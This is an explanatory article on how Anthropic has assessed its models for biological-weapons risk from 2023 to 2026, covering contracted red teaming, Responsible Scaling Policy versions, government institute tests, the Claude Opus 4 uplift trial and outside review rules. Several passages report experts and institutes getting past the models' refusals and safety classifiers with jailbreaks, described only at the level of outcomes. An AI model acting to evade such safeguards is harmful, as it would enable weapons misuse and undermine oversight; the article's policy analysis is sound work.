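# Anthropic's stance on who should assess its models for biological weapons risk

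## 2023 to March 2024: hired experts, a company policy and the case for outside testing

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude family of language models. It tests its models for several dangers, including how much they could help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Since 2023 it has also told governments that a company's own tests are not enough. Its practice has not always matched its proposals on who should assess models instead of, or alongside, the company that makes them.

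Assessing a model involves four jobs: building the tests, running them on the model, judging from the results how dangerous the model is, and deciding whether to release it. A developer can do all four. It can also hire a specialist firm to write the questions, do the other three jobs itself, and truthfully say that outside experts took part. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "third-party testing", which means that someone other than the developer runs or checks the tests, unless they know which jobs the third party did.

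Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a weapon with the model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from a model in order to measure that help. Red teaming can show that a model gives out dangerous knowledge, but measuring uplift also requires a comparison group working without the model, because the same knowledge may be available in a library.

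### Why biology is hard to assess

Working biologists never write down much of what they know, such as what a reaction looks like when it is ready, or a step that everyone in the laboratory takes but the protocol omits. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, and written exams don't test it. Two studies from February 2026 show how much that can matter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems to solve at a computer, and those with language models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that model the work of making a virus. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers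 off. Four of those 77 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%).

That does not prove there was no uplift. So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But anyone who had only the computer-based results would have expected a much larger effect.

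Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. In Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), four of its staff explained that certain red teaming needs people with security clearances, who may then be unable to tell the developer what they found, leaving it with a warning it cannot act on. A model might also produce legally controlled information, and the tester's legal position in that case was unclear. When Anthropic later built a filter for nuclear questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency could not share classified material and the company could not share its users' conversations, so they exchanged invented prompts.

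Publishing a good test of dangerous biology would give attackers something close to a list of what they most need to know, along with a guide to marking the answers. Anthropic has therefore kept the details of its testing private, so outsiders cannot check whether the questions were hard enough or the marking was fair, and have to rely on whoever holds the test.

### Gryphon Scientific and the red teaming of 2023

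In early 2023 Anthropic asked Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, to red-team its models. The fullest public account comes from the firm's executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession*, 2024). He told a Senate forum that the firm had worked with model developers since February 2023, using staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023).

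Gryphon wrote a rubric of several dozen questions aimed at gaps in knowledge throughout the process of developing a weapon. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the staff asked every question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and a few critical ones nearly always. Gryphon and the developers then asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times on versions that simulated the models of several months or a year before. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the same study would probably have found the risk low a year earlier, and might have come too late a year later.

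Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published on 26 July 2023, reports that the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who learned to converse with the model and get past its refusals. They used a secure interface without the monitoring that runs on the public product. The model gave sophisticated, accurate, expert-level answers often in some areas, but only occasionally in most. Larger models did better. Anthropic thought a model without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone, and judged the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It also reported that filtering the model's output and changing its training made harmful answers rarer.

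Gryphon's staff were very probably among the experts mentioned in the July post, though there may have been others. Anthropic referred only to "top biosecurity experts" in that post and to "world-class biosecurity experts" in the Senate testimony the day before. In *Red teaming and model evaluations*, part of its 2023 reply to the British government, it wrote that it had contracted with "a third party". Casagrande named Anthropic in December 2023, and in March 2024 Anthropic named Gryphon as a firm it had subcontracted to build tests. The dates fit, since February to July is six months, but neither document settles whether this was the same work.

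The weak point of all this work was the lack of an adequate comparison between people with a model and people without one. Among the experiments Anthropic still wanted to run was a measurement of how much faster people work with a model than with a search engine. Casagrande called the lack of any sufficiently large comparison a "major shortcoming". The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had worked with Gryphon on a small one, in which several teams of similar experience planned an attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. By Casagrande's preliminary account, the teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but no better on the science. The operational advantage apparently did not hold up, because RAND concluded in its final results that the existing models had not measurably changed the risk. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin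 of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that RAND's study, like a similar one by OpenAI, had tested only whether people could get information, not whether they could make anything with it.

Gryphon built a rubric, put its questions to the models and formed a view of the danger. It made that view public within limits, which is more than many contractors do. Anthropic decided to release Claude 2 in July 2023. Gryphon was under contract to Anthropic, so it was not an independent evaluator in the sense of having no financial interest in the developer. Anthropic seems to have recognized this lack of independence, since its July post ends by calling for new and impartial third parties to run national security tests.

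### What Anthropic asked of Washington in 2023

Anthropic made its first detailed request for outside testing in June 2023, in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that had asked how to hold AI developers accountable. According to Anthropic's summary, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, the company wanted the government to require external red teaming before developers could release advanced systems. The testing could be done by a central body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, or by many researchers with access to the models. Regulators would also set a risk threshold. A developer could release a model below it once someone had verified compliance. If a model exceeded the threshold and the safeguards were insufficient, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify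 regulators. Anthropic acknowledged in the comment that nearly all the people who knew how to red-team an AI model worked for AI companies, so the law could not require outside testing until there were good outside testers.

On 25 July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) argued that certain steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that can't be found through search engines or in textbooks, and that the scarcity of this expertise protects the public. He said the models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw "a substantial risk" that they would fill in all of them if developers did not add safeguards.

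Amodei proposed a "testing and auditing regime" like those for cars and aircraft. New models would have to pass safety tests during training and again before release, with priority given to national security risks, and NIST would oversee the process. The big AI companies had just promised the White House that they would do such testing voluntarily, but Amodei wanted a law requiring all developers to test their models and pass before deployment. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records his spoken remarks, in which he specified that the tests should include some "by third parties and national security experts in Government". His proposal would begin to take the fourth job out of the company's hands, at least on paper, since a developer could not lawfully release a model that failed. He did not say which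 official would declare the failure. NIST is a measurement agency, and overseeing tests would not in itself give it the power to forbid a product.

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ran out between July 2025 and July 2026. On knowledge, the forecast looks about right. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out meaningful uplift to people with basic scientific training. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. Those with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those with only the internet. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing its models as "approaching or exceeding expert performance" on hard scientific tasks, in a company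 report quoted by the American broadcaster KEYT. Whether a model can carry a novice through the laboratory work is less clear. The trial by Hong and colleagues found at most a modest benefit, but it used models that are now well over a year old. And because Amodei's warning was about models without safeguards, the absence of such an attack would be weak evidence about whether he was right.

### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

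No law followed in 2023, but Anthropic wrote rules for itself. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September (Anthropic, 2023). The policy's basic rule is that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous capability, Anthropic must stop unless it has certain protections in place.

The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a scheme that Anthropic borrowed loosely from the biosafety levels of laboratories. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that may offer some weapons-related information a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse over a baseline of search engines and textbooks. (Other companies' models do not count towards the baseline. Otherwise each developer could excuse its own dangerous model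 by pointing to everybody else's.)

During training, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing effort that also accounts for better methods, and also every three months. It intended the tests to trigger early, leaving a margin before the model became dangerous. If a test was triggered and the ASL-3 security measures were ready, training could continue under them. If they were not ready, Anthropic would pause and study the result. If it concluded that the model really was close to the next level, it would wait for the protections. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model only if world-class experts had also attacked it, with its safeguards in place, for "many dozens of hours" per topic without getting seriously useful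 help.

Anthropic was developing its biology threat models and tests with outside biosecurity experts, through a written report and a series of workshops. These may well be the workshops of more than 20 experts that Casagrande described to the Senate forum. But the company ran the tests, read the results and made the decision. A member of its own staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was responsible for seeing that it kept its commitments. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that now elects most of the board, and both would see the test results. Anthropic mentioned external audits only in a sketch of ASL-4, a level it had not yet defined, and those auditors would verify that the protections existed. It withheld its first biology evaluations from publication. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, another part of Anthropic's reply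 to the British government, describes the RSP as protocols the company was "unilaterally adopting".

Self-assessment looks weakest in the provision for overcautious tests. Some such provision is reasonable, because early tests are crude and will raise false alarms. But the company that decides whether an alarm was false is also the one losing money each day its training run is paused. When Anthropic announced the policy, it compared it to the pre-market testing that car and aircraft makers do. The comparison is only half right, because regulators in those industries can keep a product off the market.

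### The argument of March 2024

Six months later Anthropic made much the same criticism of itself. *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) calls testing under the RSP insufficient because it rests on "self-governance decisions made by single, private sector actors". This objection covers two problems. The public has no particular reason to take a developer's word that its own product is safe, and a voluntary policy binds only the company that adopts it, so a careless competitor can release the dangerous model anyway. A stricter RSP would not solve the second problem. Anthropic therefore concluded that testing must be broadly trusted and must apply to every frontier developer, as testing does in the food, medicine and aircraft industries. It added that general-purpose models fit badly into sector-by-sector rules, because the same model may be used in any sector.

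It proposed testing in two stages. Companies would first put their own models through a fast, automated set of tests covering a wide area, tuned to avoid false negatives (dangerous models passed as safe). Because this tuning produces many false alarms, a second, more thorough test would check the flagged models, probably with human experts drawing out what each model can do. The first stage is automated because suitable experts are scarce, and the red teaming of 2023 took more than 150 hours of their time, which nobody can spend on every model.

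Letting the company run the first stage is risky. If it does a poor job of drawing out its model's abilities, or if the questions are out of date, a dangerous model will pass and the experts will never see it. Anthropic asked for practice runs, some under third-party oversight, to make sure outsiders could validate the tests. That would help, provided the validators check how hard the company tried to draw out the model's abilities as well as its score.

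Anthropic expected several kinds of tester:

- Private firms would build tests under contract, as Gryphon had done, or would carry out tests that the law requires, much as accounting firms audit other companies' books.
- Universities, many of which already had free or cheap access to models, might run testing programmes of their own, some of them under government supervision.
- Governments would directly carry out a small number of tests that the law requires, above all for national security.

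Anthropic argued that governments should take on that last task because some questions about weapons depend on classified information, and only certain governments can evaluate the answers. Companies and academics, it said, can write most tests. But a private firm without access to the classified information would not know whether a model's answer was trivial or alarming. This is a good argument for having governments run the tests that involve secrets, but it does not show that they should judge the whole biological risk, much of which concerns unclassified science. It also brings back the problem that a tester with a security clearance may not be able to explain a bad result to the developer.

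The post is vaguest about what would follow from a bad result. Anthropic expected that the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing before a model could be widely released. But if a model could meaningfully speed up the making of a biological weapon, the post says Anthropic would either remove the capability or restrict it to customers whose identity it had checked, and would make sure the relevant agencies knew. In that scenario, nobody else has the power to stop the release. Under the proposals in the previous year's comment and testimony, a model that failed would have stayed off the market.

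Anthropic's position partly reflected caution about regulation. Rules burden both the agency that enforces them and the company that obeys them, and they are hard to remove once passed. Anthropic therefore advocated what it called "minimal viable policy", a small, well-defined set of compulsory tests for only the largest and most computationally intensive systems. Anthropic thought that tests that were easy to administer but did not measure safety would achieve nothing, and that accurate tests that were very hard to administer would favour rich companies.

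### The objection from regulatory capture

Anthropic is a well-funded developer asking the government to regulate its industry, and the obvious objection is the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, warned Amodei and the other witnesses that "agencies become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate". He favoured letting private citizens sue as a remedy, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

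Anthropic granted that a well-capitalised AI company could capture almost any policy, and that its own ideas about restricting openly released models were especially prone to this. It described itself as "not an impartial actor" on those models, since it sells closed ones. It argued that third-party testing is less open to capture than most policies, because it builds expertise outside the large companies and a narrow set of tests keeps costs down for small ones. Anthropic contrasted this with industry-led consortia, which tend to favour compliance that only big firms can afford.

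This is a fair answer to the worry that testing rules would shut out smaller competitors, if the tests stay as few and as cheap as Anthropic hoped. It is a weaker answer to Blumenthal's worry, because an agency can depend on an industry for its knowledge even when no rule is unfair. Anthropic's own experience suggests how that happens. When the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, audited its models for dangerous autonomous abilities, Anthropic had to provide substantial scientific and engineering help. Anthropic concluded afterwards that the auditors would have found more if they had told the company more about their methods. That is probably true, and it means that an auditor who keeps a proper distance may get a worse measurement. The accounting comparison has a similar flaw, because the company under audit generally picks and pays the auditor. Anthropic's proposal best meets the objection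 by requesting public money for NIST and for government computing resources that academics could use, because testers with their own budget and engineers need less help from the companies they test.

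## Late 2024 to 2025: government testers and the decision on Claude Opus 4

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, which gave Anthropic somewhere to send its models for the government testing it wanted. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI is part of NIST, the agency Amodei had wanted to oversee testing.

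UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its US counterpart. In August the US institute signed an agreement with Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. No law required any of this, and access did not guarantee a thorough test. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from that June, speculated that UK AISI had had only shallow access, partly because Anthropic described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. This was a guess based on Anthropic's silence, but the concern is sound, because a tester who keeps meeting refusals can miss abilities that patient users will later find.

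### The joint test of October 2024

Much more is public about the institutes' joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024 and acknowledged the test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them four weeks after it.

For its biology tests, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research work from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It chose five of the eight question sets, with 1,166 questions on DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, figures and tables. FutureHouse had already put the questions to PhD-level biologists, and the institute used their scores as the baseline. Those biologists could use software on the cloning and sequence questions, so the institute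 gave the model a programming environment with standard bioinformatics packages for those two sets.

The model did clearly worse than the biologists on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences. Without the software, it did much worse than the biologists on sequences, so a test without tools would have understated what a real user could get from the model.

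None of these questions concerned weapons. The US institute acknowledged this and added that trials with people doing real laboratory work would better indicate the model's effect. UK AISI kept its own biology findings private. The institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a separate exercise in which both routinely bypassed the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to answer what it should refuse. The safeguards would therefore have done little to stop users from getting any dangerous knowledge the model had.

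The institutes told readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had no veto, and Anthropic made the release decision. For the first time, a government body had tested Claude and published a score, but it had not publicly judged the biological risk.

### Version 2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

A week before that release, on 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced its first RSP with version 2.0. It dropped the tests it had specified in advance, arguing that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger too early. Version 2.0 instead required staff to make an affirmative case, whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had fully assessed, that the new model was still far enough below each danger threshold.

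Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires staff to map the likely routes to harm and test the model for the skills needed for them. Staff must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out, using a version of the model without safety training. They must also forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If they cannot make the case that the model is below the threshold, Anthropic acts as though the model had crossed it.

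The policy's known-weapons threshold, CBRN-3, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by significantly helping people with basic scientific or technical training to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. The policy compares this with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for a model that could bring a team with the skills of new PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme.

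Staff write up their case in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to accept it and whether to release the model. If they decide to go ahead, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release. Anthropic promised to seek outside experts' input while developing and running its assessments, but said only that it "may" also do so before final decisions. About once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

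In one respect this is stricter than a fixed test, because doubt now counts against the model. But Anthropic still assesses its own models, as it did under the first version. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted that nobody could specify all the right safeguards in advance. But it argued that looser rules make the procedure for applying them more important, and that this procedure was little more than a decision by two people at the company. It called for strong third-party auditing.

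An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that no third party could yet carry out such an audit and that the company was funding new evaluators. Someone from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, thought this gave the wrong impression. METR was short of staff and could not promise every company thorough tests at short notice, but this person thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than a lack of capacity or expertise.

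For biology, the employee's reply seems about half right. Competent testers did exist, since two government institutes were testing a Claude model that same month. But auditing a company's whole argument about risk is a bigger job than running tests, and nobody had done such an audit for an RSP. The shortage of auditors is partly circular, though, because an organisation has little reason to build an audit team until a developer promises it the necessary access.

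### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic could not make the case required by version 2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes how the company reached its decision. An internal group, the Frontier Red Team, tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and wrote the Capability Report. A second internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised the report. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

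Outside organisations built most of the biology tests. Deloitte is the consultancy that bought Gryphon Scientific's business in 2024, SecureBio is a biosecurity non-profit, and Signature Science is an American research contractor. These are the six tests that Anthropic lists for the known-weapons threshold:

| Test | Builder | Runner | Scorer | Line set in advance | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
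| Uplift trial | Anthropic, with a Deloitte rubric | Anthropic | Deloitte | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× |
| Expert red teaming | Deloitte | Deloitte | Deloitte | None (a written judgement) | Substantially more risk in parts of the process |
| Two long virology tasks | Anthropic with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Anthropic | Anthropic | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
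| Virology questions with images | SecureBio | Anthropic | Answer key | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Deloitte | Anthropic | Outside experts | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four LAB-Bench sets | FutureHouse | Anthropic | Answer key | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

For the uplift trial, Anthropic recruited groups of 8 to 10 people through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave them up to two days to plan how to acquire a weapon. The control group, which had only the internet, averaged 25% on Deloitte's rubric. A group that also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, and a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, though every participant in the trial made critical errors.

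Uplift here is the Opus 4 group's average score divided by the other group's. That is 63 ÷ 25, or about 2.5 (Anthropic gives 2.53, presumably from unrounded scores). To reach the 2.8 line, the Opus 4 group would have needed to average 2.8 × 25 = 70%, so its score was seven points within the acceptable range. But Anthropic gave each average a margin of 13 points. If those margins describe uncertainty in the averages, and both averages were off by the full amount in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 50 ÷ 38 = 1.3 or as high as 76 ÷ 12 = 6.3. Anthropic concluded that 2.53 was too close to the line to rule out the danger.

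The upper line was five times the control group's score of 25%, or 125%, which makes sense only if a plan can score more than 100%, as Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. If scores stop at 100%, a group of perfect plans would have produced a ratio of 4, and the trial could have reached the upper line only if the control group had scored 20% or less. Anthropic also stated the line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg guess that this means the gain divided by the model group's score. If so, the two versions are equivalent, because (*m* − *c*) ÷ *m* equals 0.8 exactly when the model group's score *m* is five times the control group's score *c*. Opus 4's raw uplift would then be 38 ÷ 63, or about 0.6.

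Deloitte's red teaming came closest to an outside judgement of the risk. Over three days, Deloitte staff questioned versions of the model with and without safety training, then wrote a report on whether releasing it without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. Only Anthropic's summary of a few lines is public. According to that summary, Deloitte found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but the model also made critical errors that would have defeated many attackers.

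Opus 4 scored 83% on the first virology task, which allowed it five attempts. This was above the 80% threshold that Anthropic had set for ruling the danger in. Its 72% on the second task fell in the range that called for further evaluation. Anthropic said these scores increased its concern, but did not treat them as conclusive.

The benchmarks were less informative. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts on the virology questions, so the test could no longer rule out risk. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions (17 against 18), and Anthropic thought human marking made the scores unreliable. LAB-Bench does show how fast the models were improving. In October 2024 the US institute had found Claude well below human experts on protocols and cloning. Seven months later Opus 4 matched or beat the experts on both, without the cloning software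 the institute had given Claude.

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 against the higher CBRN-4 threshold using a two-day session with one outside expert, a set of questions from SecureBio, and computing tasks it built with the firm Faculty. It judged the model to be far below that threshold.

US AISI and UK AISI also tested Opus 4 before its release. Anthropic described their assessments as independent and complementary to its own, and said it would send both institutes a minimally redacted copy of its Capability Report. It ran no specific tests of its own for chemical weapons and drew on the institutes' analysis. But Anthropic reported none of their findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government testers agreed with or influenced its decision on biology.

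### Why an unproven danger led to ASL-3

Anthropic never found that Opus 4 had crossed the known-weapons threshold. But version 2 of its policy required it to treat a model as though it had crossed unless it could show that the model was far enough below. It could hardly show this for Opus 4, because the uplift ratio was just under the acceptable limit, the virology score was above the upper line, and outside experts reported more risk. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 provisionally under ASL-3 and reserved the right to return it to ASL-2 if further testing cleared it. Anthropic thought Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.70×, was far enough below the threshold and kept it at ASL-2.

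The decision was also easier than it might look. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that they were necessary. The company wanted to be ready in time and to start learning from practice. That was prudent, but it means we can learn little from the episode about what Anthropic would do if its tests showed a need for protections it did not yet have.

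The ASL-3 protections are meant to stop people from getting sustained help with a weapon and outsiders from stealing the model. Separate AI models, called classifiers, monitor users' messages and Claude's replies and block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. Vetted organisations can get exemptions. Slower checks examine conversations afterwards. Anthropic offers up to $26,000 for jailbreaks that work across the whole subject, pays firms to look for them on black markets, and adjusts the classifiers when it learns of one. To protect the model from theft, Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave its systems and requires two people to authorise certain actions. In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first question and four on all eight, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment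 Safeguards Report* (2025). The policy requires the safeguards to be "robust". Anthropic took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, and judged that it had met the standard.

### Can outsiders interpret the results?

The puzzle about the 5× line was part of a wider complaint by Ho and Berg, who work at the research group Epoch AI. They reviewed eight AI companies' biological testing and concluded that, apart from the public benchmarks, readers mostly had to take the companies' word for the results. Anthropic had not published the rubric for its uplift trial or the range of possible scores. Companies also have an incentive to test too gently, since a bad result means extra safety work. Ho and Berg suggested that tests by third parties such as UK AISI, CAISI, SecureBio and RAND might deserve more trust.

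Anthropic says that some of its thresholds and results are too sensitive to publish, and that it shares the complete assessment with its red-teaming and pre-deployment testing partners. Ho and Berg accept that secrecy is partly justified. But disclosing whether the marks can exceed 100% would not have helped an attacker, and it would have let readers know whether the upper line was within reach.

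Other companies disclosed less. Ho and Berg counted ten biology tests for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no clear risk thresholds for individual tests at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 because the evidence, though limited, made the danger plausible.

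Limited evidence is a much better reason to add protections than to leave them off, so the complaint applies more strongly to Sonnet 4 than to Opus 4. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, but acknowledged that the uplift trial had used an earlier snapshot of the model that was probably less capable than the released version. It did not expect further testing to change the outcome, though readers had no way to check this.

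### The change to the security rule

Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. It narrowed the list of people whom ASL-3 security must stop from stealing the model. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or can request temporary access.

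Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, had criticised Anthropic for a different change: dropping its 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including the warning-sign tests, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic correctly answered that its current policy defines the capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the policy does not include the tests. When a commenter brought up the security rule, Lovely called it the more significant retreat.

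Anthropic explained the security change in the policy's changelog. The danger at the known-weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft. Only a few employees would be capable of stealing the model, so Anthropic did not think they significantly affected the risk. This argument is reasonable about likelihood but less convincing about consequences. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but a thief could post the model online, giving everyone a copy without safeguards that Anthropic could not recall.

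Anthropic relaxed a requirement just before it had to meet it, which invites suspicion. A spokesperson told Lovely that the company cannot change the policy whenever it likes, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change and the board must approve it. That process puts some check on the two people who make the release decisions, but they also propose changes to the rules they apply, and no outside body has to agree.

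## 2026: outside review of Anthropic's own risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its RSP again on 24 February 2026. Version 3 gives outsiders a formal role in reviewing the company's judgement of risk. But unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, Anthropic has to get one in only one situation, which concerns automated AI research, not biology.

### How assessment works under version 3

Concern about competitors led to the rewrite. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to protections that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It therefore lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the industry, and says it cannot commit to following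 those recommendations if others don't.

In one of those recommendations, Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and "which such arguments are adequate", but for now it judges its own arguments.

Anthropic assesses the risks of its models in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers every public model and some internal ones, along with their safeguards, whereas a system card covers a model at its release. Staff with the relevant expertise write the draft, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic "will usually" ask trusted outsiders for feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. The board and the Trust are told of the decision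 afterwards, and they have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway.

Under version 2, doubt about a model's safety counted against it. Version 3 moves most of this burden of proof into its recommendations, under which a developer "should make a strong argument" for safety. Anthropic itself promises to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold.

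### When Anthropic must get a review

The policy requires an outside review only when the Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can determine that the second condition is met.

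| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Outside review of the Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Optional |
| Novel weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Optional |
| Automated AI research | Security research, closer monitoring of internal development, alignment assessments and better red teaming | Compulsory if the public version has significant redactions |

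Anthropic already treats several of its models as past the known-weapons threshold, but this does not require it to seek outside review. A model that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon would not trigger that requirement either. The research threshold is distant. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reached double its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic saw some acceleration but not yet a doubling.

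This is an odd limit on outside review. The redaction condition implies that outsiders should check what the public can't read, and biology is the subject on which a company has the best reasons to withhold information. Anthropic explains that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review, and that it is treating the practice as an experiment. That is a fair reason to start small, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic started with AI research. Risk Reports are also published on a separate schedule from model releases, so reviewing every biology section need not delay a model.

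Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, which Anthropic must then arrange. The Trust can request one for biology at any time. It did not request a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time. The policy also lets Anthropic keep such a review private, so the Trust could learn that an outsider disagreed with the company without the public knowing.

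### What reviewers receive

Anthropic has written fairly demanding rules for the reviews it does arrange. Reviewers must know how to test models for dangerous abilities and how such tests can give misleading results. They must also have reasons to be candid, which excludes a team whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at the company. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

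Reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic can withhold from them only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it expects to spend some time answering their questions. It may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as at least one reads each section. It asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on the report's information, reasoning and redactions, on any disagreements, and on how to reduce the risk. Reviewers can't publish confidential material such as a model's architecture or size, but they can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

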